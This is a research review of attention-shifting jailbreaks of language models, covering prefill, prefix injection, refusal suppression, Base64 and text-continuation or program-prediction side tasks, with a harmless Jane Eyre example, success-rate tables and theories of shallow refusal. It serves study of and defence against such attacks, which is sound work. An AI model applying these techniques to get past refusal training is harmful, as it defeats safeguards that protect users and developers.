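# Attention-Shifting Jailbreaks of Language Models

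## What an attention-shifting jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. An attention-shifting jailbreak does this by replacing the direct question with another task, called the *side task*, set up so that doing it well means writing the prohibited content. The prompt openly asks the model to do the side task, such as finishing a paragraph, predicting what a program prints, translating a passage or solving a puzzle. The category's name comes from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023), which classified jailbreak prompts that users had shared online.

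As a harmless example, suppose a library runs a chat assistant that discusses novels, and its developers have trained it never to give away an ending. When a reader asks how *Jane Eyre* ends, the assistant declines and offers to talk about the opening chapters. The model could still describe the ending, since its training text included the novel and many essays about it, but the developers' training has made it unlikely to do so when someone asks.

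### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

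Pretraining adjusts the model on an enormous body of text so that it gives high probability to the token that came next. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often come in lists (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

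Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers. One stage, instruction fine-tuning, shows the model examples of instructions with good responses. Lambert explains that this stage keeps the pretraining objective but applies it only to the tokens of the response. Another stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, compares whole responses and moves the model towards the kind that people prefer.

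Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the goal as a model that follows instructions across a wide range of tasks but refuses requests that break its developer's policies. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) write in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that this often means training the model to put high probability on the opening words of a refusal immediately after a harmful prompt. In the library example, when a user asks about an ending, the model is far more likely to start its answer with "I'm sorry" than with "Jane".

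Every model of this kind, chat-trained or not, still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers. A refusal is also a continuation, which training has made likely in certain contexts, and whoever writes the prompt controls much of the context.

### The user's turn and the model's turn

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. The *chat template* is the software that converts the conversation into this sequence. It gives each message a role and puts special marker tokens between messages. The usual roles are *system* (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), *user* and *assistant*. A typical template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the reply is whatever the model generates from there to its end-of-turn marker. The details vary by model family. *The Geometry of Harmfulness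 in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different markers for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and Gemma's template has no system role.

The library could also protect endings by writing the rule into the system prompt. Some researchers count breaking such a rule as a jailbreak too. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) included tasks that required participants to get round arbitrary restrictions in a system prompt or extract a secret word from it. The narrower sense of jailbreak covers only what the model was trained to refuse, as in the library assistant's case.

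A chat user controls the text in the user's turn but none of the text after it. If the user pastes in half a paragraph about *Jane Eyre* and asks the model to finish it, that half-paragraph comes before the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still generates its reply from the first token, so it can begin with a refusal.

*Prefill* is text on the other side of that marker, at the start of the model's own reply. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues, where $x$ is the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ are the $k$ tokens that someone has put in the model's mouth, the first token the model really generates is

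$$y_{k+1}\sim P_M(\cdot\mid x,\hat{y}_{1:k})$$

A prefill such as "In the last chapter, Jane" occupies the place where the library assistant would normally begin its refusal. The model can still decline, but it would have to do so mid-sentence.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machine can prefill, because they control the whole sequence. When people use a model through a company's programming interface, the company decides whether they can prefill. Anthropic documents prefill as a way to constrain part of a response, and adds that models without support for it return an error. According to a release note from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and all later Claude models lack that support.

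Prefill isn't strictly a side task, because it leaves the question in place and only supplies the start of the answer. But it is closely related to prompts that ask a model to continue a partial answer, and the two are easy to confuse. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), excludes prefill from its threat model. The survey aims to measure failures that come from the model's own behaviour, and it classes prefill as outside manipulation.

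### The boundary with role play

Attention shifting is defined by contrast with role play, the best-known way to jailbreak a chat model. In the library example, a role-play prompt might tell the assistant that it is a retired professor at a dinner party and that the guest beside her has just asked how *Jane Eyre* ends. The prompt changes the setting, but someone is still asking how the novel ends, and the assistant can play the professor well only by answering.

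Liu and colleagues call this *pretending*, and define it as changing the context of the conversation while keeping its intention. They define an attention-shifting prompt as one that changes both. (Their third type, privilege escalation, tries to get the model to drop its restrictions outright, for instance by invoking a "developer mode".) "Intention" is ambiguous here, because the person typing wants the same thing in every case, and only the task stated in the prompt differs. One way to tell the two types apart is to ignore the setting and ask what would count as doing the task properly. The professor would have to answer the question, while the reader with half a paragraph would have to write the other half.

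Many real prompts combine attention shifting with pretending. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts, and their percentages imply that five had an attention-shifting element and that four of those five also used pretending. The fifth asks the model to guess the output of a function, but even it opens by inviting the model to imagine that the function exists. A later exercise at Sapienza University of Rome also suggests that attackers mix techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian model and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations with seven families of technique. They found that most conversations carried several labels, and the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296. But the conversations averaged about three adversarial prompts each, so two labels on one conversation may mean that a student tried one technique and then another.

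Nor do researchers agree on where the boundary runs, or on whether it deserves a line of its own:

- *JailBound* (2026) separates "scenario nesting", which takes in role play and fiction, from "formal language exploitation", which turns a request into code or structured data. It has a further class for hybrids.
- Giarrusso and colleagues keep impersonation and fiction apart from a family they call "cognitive overload and attention misalignment". Yet they file text completion under a different family, goal conflict, with a note that it overlaps, and they put instructions inside code comments under obfuscation.
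- Xu and colleagues have a single "strategy-based" type, whose definition covers persona appeals as well as framings that make an unsafe request look like a harmless task.

Figures for "attention-shifting" attacks in one paper may cover different prompts from figures with a similar label in another. The type of task is a more reliable guide to what a figure covers than the category name.

### The families of side task

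**Continuing a text or a partial answer.** The reader gives the library assistant the beginning of a study-guide entry on *Jane Eyre* and asks it to complete the entry in the same style. The fragment summarizes the plot accurately up to the last few chapters and stops mid-sentence. The reader hasn't asked how the novel ends, but the entry is incomplete without the ending, and the most natural next sentence is the one the assistant was trained not to write. The fragment can also be a story, an article, a list with its later items missing, or an answer that seems to have broken off. In each case, it sets the subject and tone before the model generates anything.

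**Predicting or completing a program.** The reader describes a program that takes the title of a novel, looks up a plot summary and prints the summary's last line, then asks what it would print for *Jane Eyre*. No table of summaries exists and no code runs, so the model has to supply the last line itself to give a plausible output. All that remains of the original question is the title, which is now an input to the program. In a variant, the reader gives the model unfinished code, such as a partial table of titles and endings, and asks it to fill in the gap as a programming assistant would.

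Liu and colleagues also list translation and logical reasoning as side tasks, and summarizing is another. A logic puzzle about the household at Thornfield might give a few clues about who marries whom but omit a premise that only someone who knows the last chapter could supply. A translation prompt might ask for a short account of the plot in French, and then for an English translation of it.

An attack that asks for a translation or summary may only return material that was already in the prompt. If the reader pastes in the final chapter and asks for a summary, the assistant gives away an ending the reader already has. This technically meets the definition of a jailbreak, since the model was meant to refuse that kind of output, but the reader learns nothing. The study-guide entry and the imaginary program differ because the model has to supply the content. When a summarizing or translating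 attack scores well, it is worth checking how much of the prohibited material was already in the prompt.

There are competing hypotheses about why a model that refuses the plain question complies in these cases, but the definition doesn't depend on which of them is right.

### Counting a success

The standard measure is the *attack success rate*: the share of prohibited requests for which the output counts as harmful compliance. The *judge* decides what counts, and may be a person, a set of rules or another model. Xu and colleagues write the procedure out. An attacker transforms a harmful prompt $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$ into a jailbreak prompt $P_j=\mathcal{T}(P_{\mathrm{harm}})$, the model returns a response $R$ to $P_j$, and the attack succeeds if

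$$\mathrm{Judge}(R,\,P_{\mathrm{harm}})=\text{true}$$

The judge compares the response with the original request, not the rewritten one. This matters for side tasks because a response can help with the side task without answering the original request. If the library assistant responds to the program prompt by clearly explaining how lookup tables work but reveals nothing about *Jane Eyre*, the attack has failed. A confident but invented ending is harder to score, because the model didn't refuse but the reader still doesn't know how the book ends. A judge that checks only for refusals would record a success, but one that checks whether the response serves the original request might not, if it can tell that the ending is wrong.

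The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Liu and colleagues put each question to the model five times with each prompt, graded the responses by hand and reported successes as a share of all attempts. Struppek and colleagues used two classifier models as judges. Their main results apply a strict standard to each response, counting it only if both judges score it at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But they count a strategy as successful on a request if any of its five variants works, and their broadest figure counts a request as a success if any of 115 tries across 23 strategies works.

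Counting only the best of many tries can greatly raise the reported success rate. Suppose each try independently has a 5% chance of success. Counting every try gives a rate of 5%, counting the best of five gives about 23%, and counting the best of 115 gives more than 99%, although the model behaves the same way in each case. A best-of-many figure is still informative when the plain request gets the same number of tries, and Struppek and colleagues do run that comparison.

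Even a carefully measured success rate doesn't fully describe an attack. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

### The word "attention"

In machine learning, attention is also a technical term. It is the computation by which a transformer, the design behind most current language models, draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, giving some more weight than others. The term "attention-shifting" began as a description of prompts, not of those weights. Liu and colleagues graded responses from ChatGPT, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Their statement that the model may be "unaware" of what it reveals during a side task is therefore a guess.

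Researchers can use models with public weights to study whether attention inside the model really moves. *Attention Slipping* (2025), for instance, splits a jailbreak prompt into the part that carries the unsafe request and the text around it, and computes attention scores as the attack proceeds. Its opening example is GCG, which gives the model no side task and instead searches automatically for a string of tokens that stops it from refusing.

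## Explanations of why side tasks work

The library assistant declines when a reader asks how *Jane Eyre* ends, then writes the ending when the same reader asks it to finish a study guide. Researchers have offered four explanations for failures of this kind:

- **Competing objectives:** the training to follow instructions and continue text outweighs the training to refuse.
- **Mismatched generalization:** refusal training never covered half-finished study guides.
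- **Shallow refusal:** the model settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply, and the side task gives the reply a different start.
- **Diversion:** the side task weakens the model's recognition that the request is one it should refuse.

All four explanations could be true at once, so a successful jailbreak by itself doesn't favour any of them. To tell them apart, researchers need an observation that at least one of them rules out.

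### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. An attacker can write a prompt that forces the model to choose between producing prohibited output and giving a response that its training in text prediction and instruction following heavily penalizes.

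The training objective itself contains the conflict. *Mission Impossible* (2024) writes the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,e)\right]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\mathrm{LM}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x)\right)$$

Training aims to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. The term $r(x,e)$ is the reward for giving response $e$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the model in training is from that of the instruction-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. So if the earlier model would have answered a question, learning to refuse it increases this penalty. Wei and colleagues make the same argument about InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose objective also included a term for predicting pretraining text.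 They conclude that a larger model wouldn't remove the conflict. That seems right, but the existence of a trade-off in the objective doesn't show that it caused any particular jailbreak to succeed.

In the study-guide case, a refusal disobeys the instruction to finish the entry and is an unlikely continuation of the fragment. The competing-objectives explanation therefore predicts that removing the conflict should bring the refusal back. Suppose the reader adds that the assistant may write "ending withheld" and the entry will still count as complete. The assistant can then decline with almost no conflict. If it gives away the ending about as often as before, the conflict wasn't what made it comply.

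### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns abilities that its refusal training never covered. When a prompt uses one of those abilities, the model can respond competently but has not learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, and they think its safety training probably contained no such instructions.

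*Mission Impossible* gives a statistical version of this idea, in which the amount of preference data limits how much of the model's possible output can be made safe by training.

If this explanation is right, training a model to refuse requests in one format should stop only the attacks that use that format. For example, fine-tuning the library assistant to decline to complete half-finished study guides should stop that attack but leave the imaginary program that prints endings about as effective as before. If attacks worked as well in formats that are common in the refusal data as in formats missing from it, that would be evidence against the explanation.

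Outsiders can rarely run this test because they don't know what a company's refusal data contains. That makes it too easy to attribute any successful attack to a gap in coverage after the fact. But if the explanation is right, a model that can't do the side task also shouldn't be vulnerable to attacks that use it, and anyone can check this.

### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks. They used competing objectives to build *prefix injection*, which asks the model to begin its reply with a set phrase, and *refusal suppression*, which sets rules against the usual wording of a refusal. Unlike prefill, prefix injection requires the model to generate the phrase itself. They used mismatched generalization to build the Base64 attack, *distractor instructions* (the request sits among unrelated writing tasks) and imitation of website text, which they tested by asking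 for a Wikipedia article on the topic of the request. They had 30 methods in total, including combinations, variants, four popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site and the plain request as a control.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. The main set had 32 requests: all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. A second set had 317 requests written by GPT-4, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at these requests until they had collected the data, and tested only the three best attacks on them.

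The researchers labelled every output by hand as a refusal, a harmful response on the topic of the original request, or unclear. They didn't grade accuracy, so an invented ending to *Jane Eyre* would have counted as a success. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that produced a harmful, on-topic response, so each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
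|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Prefix injection with only "Hello!" | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression, rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Distractor instructions | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| Wikipedia article | 38% | 0% | 3% |
| Wikipedia article, title first | 50% | 0% | 53% |
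| Continuing a partly filled dataset | 53% | 0% | 6% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |

On the larger set, the five-part combination scored 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. For each of the three models, at least one attack worked on every one of the 32 requests. These scores are old and don't show how often the same prompts would work on a current model. The comparisons between neighbouring rows remain more informative.

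Two of those comparisons support the competing objectives explanation. Replacing the longer prefix with "Hello!", which is just as easy to say but can naturally be followed by a refusal, reduced the attack's successes on GPT-4 from seven to two. Inverting the rules of refusal suppression reduced that attack's successes on GPT-4 from eight to none. The second comparison is slightly unfair because the inverted rules nudge the model towards apologizing, but the plain request already scored 3% or less, so the nudge could have made little difference.

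The Base64 results fit mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the encoding. Its outputs were unclear 91% of the time, and it also failed a harmless control question in Base64. The more capable GPT-4 could read it and was vulnerable. However, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Most of the effect required an encoded reply as well, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the text a model has already produced influences whether it refuses. So even their main example of mismatched generalization depends partly on the form of the reply.

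Claude's resistance to role play also seems to reflect what its safety training covered. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Three of the four popular role-play prompts never worked on it, and under two of those three it even failed a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". It seems to have learned to refuse the role-play format itself, while distractor instructions still worked on almost half the requests.

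The result for distractors is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues classify the attack as mismatched generalization, arguing that safety training hadn't explored long strings of unrelated requests, but the name suggests that it works by diverting the model's attention. A variant set one unrelated task, made the plain request, and then cancelled the unrelated task. It scored 19% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude. The model may have been less distracted because it had less extra work. But the original also embedded the request in one of the other tasks, while the variant stated it separately, so either difference could explain the drop.

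Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for a Wikipedia article worked on one of the 32 requests, while asking for the same article with its title first worked on 17. Claude refused both versions every time. The title is a harmless opening that fills the place where a refusal would normally start. Wei and colleagues classify the title instruction as a competing-objectives technique, but the result is also what one would expect if refusal depends on the first few words of the response.

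Wei and colleagues could see only what these models wrote, and they describe their confirmation of both hypotheses as indirect.

### Shallow refusal

A reply's probability, a product of next-token probabilities, splits into one factor for the opening $o$ and another for the remainder $r$:

$$P(o,r\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(r\mid x,o)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. When a reader asks plainly how a novel ends, the library assistant opens with a refusal 99% of the time and sticks to it. In the other 1% of replies it opens compliantly, and after a compliant opening it returns to refusing 5% of the time. The chance that it gives away the ending is

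$$0.01\times0.95=0.0095$$

or about 1%. Now someone supplies the compliant opening as a prefill. The first factor drops out and the assistant gives away the ending 95% of the time. Nothing in the model has changed, including its 5% chance of turning back.

Ordinary refusal tests can miss this weakness. Suppose further training raises the share of replies that open with a refusal from 99% to 99.9%, but leaves the chance of turning back after a compliant opening at 5%. The assistant then gives away endings in about 0.1% of ordinary replies and 95% of prefilled ones. If training instead left refusals at the opening at 99% and raised the chance of turning back to 90%, the ordinary rate would again be 0.1%, but the prefilled rate would be 10%.

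A side task in the user's turn changes the prompt $x$, but the model still chooses how to open its reply. If the study-guide prompt cuts refusing openings from 99% to 40%, and 95% of compliant openings lead to the ending, the assistant gives away the ending in $0.6\times0.95=57\%$ of replies. Shallow refusal explains why nearly all compliant openings lead to the ending, but one of the other explanations is needed to account for the increase in compliant openings.

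This explanation predicts that if someone forces the assistant's reply to the study-guide prompt to start with "I'm sorry, I can't", the assistant will continue to refuse. The explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete if models often started to comply and then refused partway through, or if starting with a refusal did little to prevent them from complying.

### Why refusal training favours early tokens

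Xiangyu Qi and colleagues measured how refusal training changes a model and found the change concentrated in the first few tokens of the reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) offers three informal reasons for this. People tend to put a refusal at the start of a response, so the training examples do too. The KL penalty favours changing as little as possible. Early tokens steer everything after them, so changing them efficiently changes the whole reply. Two papers from 2026 try to prove that some such concentration is unavoidable.

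Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives every complete reply $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1 and considers training that lowers expected harm while paying a KL penalty. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first $t$ tokens. In the library, "I'm sorry" takes $h_t$ close to 0. Once the assistant has said whom Jane marries, $h_t$ is 1 whatever comes next. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm, which tells training how to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$, is a sum with one term for each position:

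$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance is zero when every token the model might generate at position $t$ leads to the same expected harm. Young uses the term *harm horizon* for the point after which no token can affect the score. Beyond it, the harm term provides no training signal.

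The algebra is correct, but whether the strict theorem applies depends on where the horizon is. A reply that begins "In the last chapter, Jane" doesn't yet show whether it will be harmful, so by Young's definition it hasn't reached the horizon. The strict theorem therefore doesn't cover such a short prefill, though a weaker result still limits the signal at each position to at most a constant times the square root of the variance in harm that the position resolves.

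In the invented example, the opening accounts for about 95% of the variance and the rest of the reply for about 5%. If the same constant applies to both, the ceiling on the later signal is about 23% of the ceiling on the earlier one, so the later signal is limited but not ruled out. If the model still opened compliantly 90% of the time, as it might early in training, the rest of the reply would account for about a third of the variance. Part of the problem may be that a model that has learned to open with refusals rarely produces compliant openings, so it has few chances to learn to turn back after one.

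In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained models on preference data truncated at various points and concluded that the signal marking the preferred response is often in the early tokens. This gives some support to the idea of an early horizon, but people prefer one response to another for many reasons besides harm.

Young reports no experiments and lists several simplifications, including a known harm score and a single fixed prompt. Another complication is that a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training on early tokens also changes the model's outputs at later positions. Young predicts that these later changes won't make the model more likely to return to refusing. The supporting proof shows only that they are uncorrelated with harm, which is true of any change once the harm score can no longer change. Experiments are needed to find out whether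 models gain some ability to recover.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider training on written refusals, and also direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already finish it, so the later tokens have little left to teach. They assume that after some position the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, and prove that the sensitivity of the next-token distribution to the parameters $\theta$ is then small:

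$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\right\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

$C$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw token scores. The effect also provably persists over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps.

The paper tests the assumption by measuring next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The probabilities climb steeply after the first few tokens, as expected, but the paper describes values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language and claims only a "soft" version of the assumption. This is a big concession, because with $\epsilon=0.5$ the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees any suppression.

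When a model is trained on written refusals, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This is 0.99 for a surprising early token at 1% and 0.5 for a later token at 50%. The later token gets about half the gradient, but a refusal has many later tokens. This makes it plausible that training affects early tokens more, but doesn't show that it barely affects later ones.

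*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter dependency chains and influence all later predictions. Since this would apply to any fine-tuning on text, it can't fully explain refusal.

#### Two complications for shallow refusal

Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results are hard to explain with the simple version of shallow refusal. They let a reply begin as a refusal, inserted a short harmful span at a random later point, and had the model continue. In the library example, the reply might read "I'm sorry, I can't give away endings. In the last chapter, Jane". Such insertions succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it.

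Starting with a refusal evidently gives little protection against what comes later. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings cut the success rate of a 25-token prefill to 4%, but inserting 25 tokens later in the reply still worked 18% of the time. Lyu and colleagues conclude that models tend to continue whatever the most recent text started, and that depth isn't the root of the problem. Chat users can't insert text into the model's reply, so this finding is more relevant to the explanation than to everyday attacks.

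The difference between aligned and unaligned models doesn't have to be concentrated at the start of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation before making a decision. The difference between this model and its unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. This fits Young's account fairly well, because the training signal should be concentrated wherever the reply's harmfulness is decided, which in most chat models is the opening.

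### Diversion

Before a model can refuse a request, it has to detect in some way that the request should be refused. A side task could interfere with this by hiding the request, as the imaginary program does, or by surrounding a plainly stated request with other work.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue for the second possibility, which they call cognitive overload. They attacked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with a side task built on contrasting examples, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own output. The side task alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and combining all three succeeded 71.4% of the time.

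This evidence is thin, because the test used only 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the percentages are one category out of seven and five out of seven. The contrast task and the self-rating reached five without the persona, so the persona's extra load made no difference. Shida and colleagues, who work at a security company, took no measurements inside the model and don't identify the resource that is supposed to run out. A transformer puts every token through the same layers, however hard the task is. Overload is easier to imagine in a model like the one tested, which reasons in writing before it answers and might use that reasoning on the task instead of on safety. Shida and colleagues also credit mismatched generalization, since the model may have learned to handle each element but not the combination.

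Diversion makes the most direct prediction of the four explanations. If it is right, the harm representation, the pattern in the model's activations from which a request's harmfulness can be read, should be weaker when the question comes with a side task than when it is asked alone. Restoring the pattern should also bring the refusal back. If the pattern is just as strong and the model complies anyway, diversion is wrong for that attack. Researchers can check this in open-weight models by experimenting on their activations. Overload can also be tested without access to activations, by asking plainly how *Jane Eyre* ends alongside an unrelated exercise and seeing whether the assistant gives away the ending more often as the exercise gets harder.

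### Where the explanations overlap and where they part

The shallow-refusal and competing-objectives explanations share a mechanism. In Wei and colleagues' account of prefix injection, the model writes the requested opening phrase because it follows instructions, then continues because a refusal would be unlikely to come after that phrase. Lyu and colleagues use the same tendency toward likely continuations to explain the effect of their insertions.

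Shallow refusal can also be seen as a special case of mismatched generalization. Refusal data contains few replies that start to comply and then stop, so a compliant opening is an unfamiliar input. Young gives a related warning that a model might refuse robustly on the prompts it trained on but only shallowly on new ones.

Diversion also overlaps with mismatched generalization, because an unfamiliar format might stop a model from recognizing a harmful request. But under mismatched generalization, a model could instead recognize the request and comply because it never learned to refuse it in that format. Under competing objectives, too, a model can recognize the harm and still comply. A strong harm representation during a successful attack would therefore count against diversion but not against the other three explanations.

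Changes to training could distinguish between those three explanations. If competing objectives are the main cause, raising the reward for refusal across the board should weaken every side task, though the model would probably also refuse more harmless requests. If the problem is coverage, training on refusal examples in a single format should mainly protect against attacks in that format.

Researchers could test the shallow-refusal explanation by training a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply with a plain harmful question, without including any side tasks in the training. If side tasks then failed more often, they must have worked partly because the model did not recover after it began to comply. If they worked as well as before, the cause would more likely be how the model processes the prompt.

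## Prompts collected from users

Wei and colleagues designed most of their attacks to test a theory, while ChatGPT users wrote theirs by trial and error and shared them online. A collection of these user prompts shows fairly well what people try, but it is hard to tell from it why a prompt works, because most combine several techniques. The study that introduced the term "attention shifting" has this problem.

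### Seventy-eight prompts from a public site

Liu and colleagues took their 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked, in the spring of 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, then compared labels and revised the scheme until they agreed. They ended up with ten patterns in three types:

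- **Pretending:** playing a character, taking on a responsibility, or taking part in a research experiment.
- **Attention shifting:** text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation.
- **Privilege escalation:** imitating a superior model, entering a "sudo" mode (after the command that gives a user administrator rights), or simulating a jailbreak.

Pretending appeared in 97.44% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 17.96% and attention shifting in 6.41%. Liu and colleagues think attention-shifting prompts are rare because they take more skill to write. Whoever wrote the translation prompt, for instance, had to know two languages. But that can't be the whole reason, since anyone can paste in half a paragraph and ask the model to finish it. Users may have copied what was already popular.

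The researchers tested the prompts with 40 questions, five for each of eight scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 31,200 queries, all graded by hand. The reported success rates for the side tasks are 89.5% for translation, 79.8% for text continuation, 71.8% for logical reasoning and 69.0% for program execution. Character role play succeeded 87.4% of the time, and simulating a jailbreak had the highest rate of any pattern, at 93.5%.

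Program execution ranked last among the ten patterns. According to Liu and colleagues, this was mainly because it confused ChatGPT, which sometimes explained what the program did and missed the question inside it.

### What the success rates rest on

Two of the eight scenarios inflate all of these figures. OpenAI's policy disallowed political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, but GPT-4 answered the plain questions about them every time, including one that asked for the most effective way to target young voters. Liu and colleagues noticed this and drew no conclusions from the two scenarios, but kept them in the averages. Without them, the rates fall to 86% for translation, 73% for continuation, 62% for logic and 59% for programs.

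The rates also come from very few prompts, all tested on a single model. Each prompt was tried 25 times in each scenario, with five questions and five tries per question. The paper reports translation out of 25 attempts, continuation out of 75, and logic and programs out of 50 each, so it used one translation prompt, three continuation prompts, and two prompts each for logic and programs.

The paper doesn't name that model, but it can't be GPT-4. In the fraud scenario, the role-play prompts alone have 1,522 successes, while all 78 prompts together have only 1,491 on GPT-4. That leaves GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its totals don't quite fit either, because in two scenarios they would imply that the eight prompts without character role play had more successes than attempts.

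Finally, three of the four patterns seem to share a prompt. For each question, the paper gives the mean number of successes out of five across the prompts with a given pattern, along with the spread. When a pattern has only two prompts, those two numbers determine both scores. For example, a mean of 3 with a spread of 2 means that one prompt succeeded once and the other five times. On all 30 questions in the restricted scenarios, the weaker logic prompt has the same score as the weaker program prompt, so they are almost certainly the same prompt. The continuation figures are consistent with that prompt plus two much stronger ones. The shared prompt succeeded in 37 of 150 attempts, or 25%.

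| Side task | Prompts | All eight scenarios | Six restricted scenarios | Six restricted, without the shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 | 89.5% | 86% | 86% |
| Text continuation | 3 | 79.8% | 73% | 97% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 71.8% | 62% | 100% |
| Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 59% | 93% |

Leaving out the shared prompt moves translation from first place to last. The original ranking mostly reflects how many other prompts were averaged with the shared prompt's bad score.

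The shared prompt is very likely the one that asks the model to guess the output of an imaginary function. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, gives it as the only prompt that combines continuation, logic and program execution. If that is the shared prompt, the only side task without pretending scored 25%, while those combined with pretending scored between 86% and 100%. Role-play prompts as a group scored 83% in the same six scenarios.

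Even the 25% may have little to do with the side task. In a table in the 2024 version, the plain questions in those scenarios succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 28 of 150 attempts, or 19%. (The GPT-4 column of that table repeats the 2023 figures, so the GPT-3.5 column probably dates from the same period, but elsewhere the paper reports a rate near zero for plain questions to a newer GPT-3.5.) But a failed attempt here wasn't necessarily a refusal. The model may have only explained the code, in which case a model that understood the task better might have revealed more, and later tests of code tasks did find the opposite ranking.

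### The same prompts on newer models

For the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues ran the same prompts and questions on an earlier and a later release of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 62,400 queries. They again scored the responses by hand, checking only whether each was coherent, not whether it was accurate or would work in practice.

On the June 2023 releases, the side tasks ranked differently on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, translation scored highest at 76%, followed by programs at 54%, continuation at between 50% and 54%, and logic at 49%. On GPT-4, continuation scored highest at about 40%, followed by logic at 34%, programs at between 21% and 32%, and translation at 20%.

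These averages still include the government-decisions scenario, where both models answered the plain questions every time. That scenario adds 12.5 percentage points to each average. Without it, the average for translation on GPT-4 drops from 20% to about 9%.

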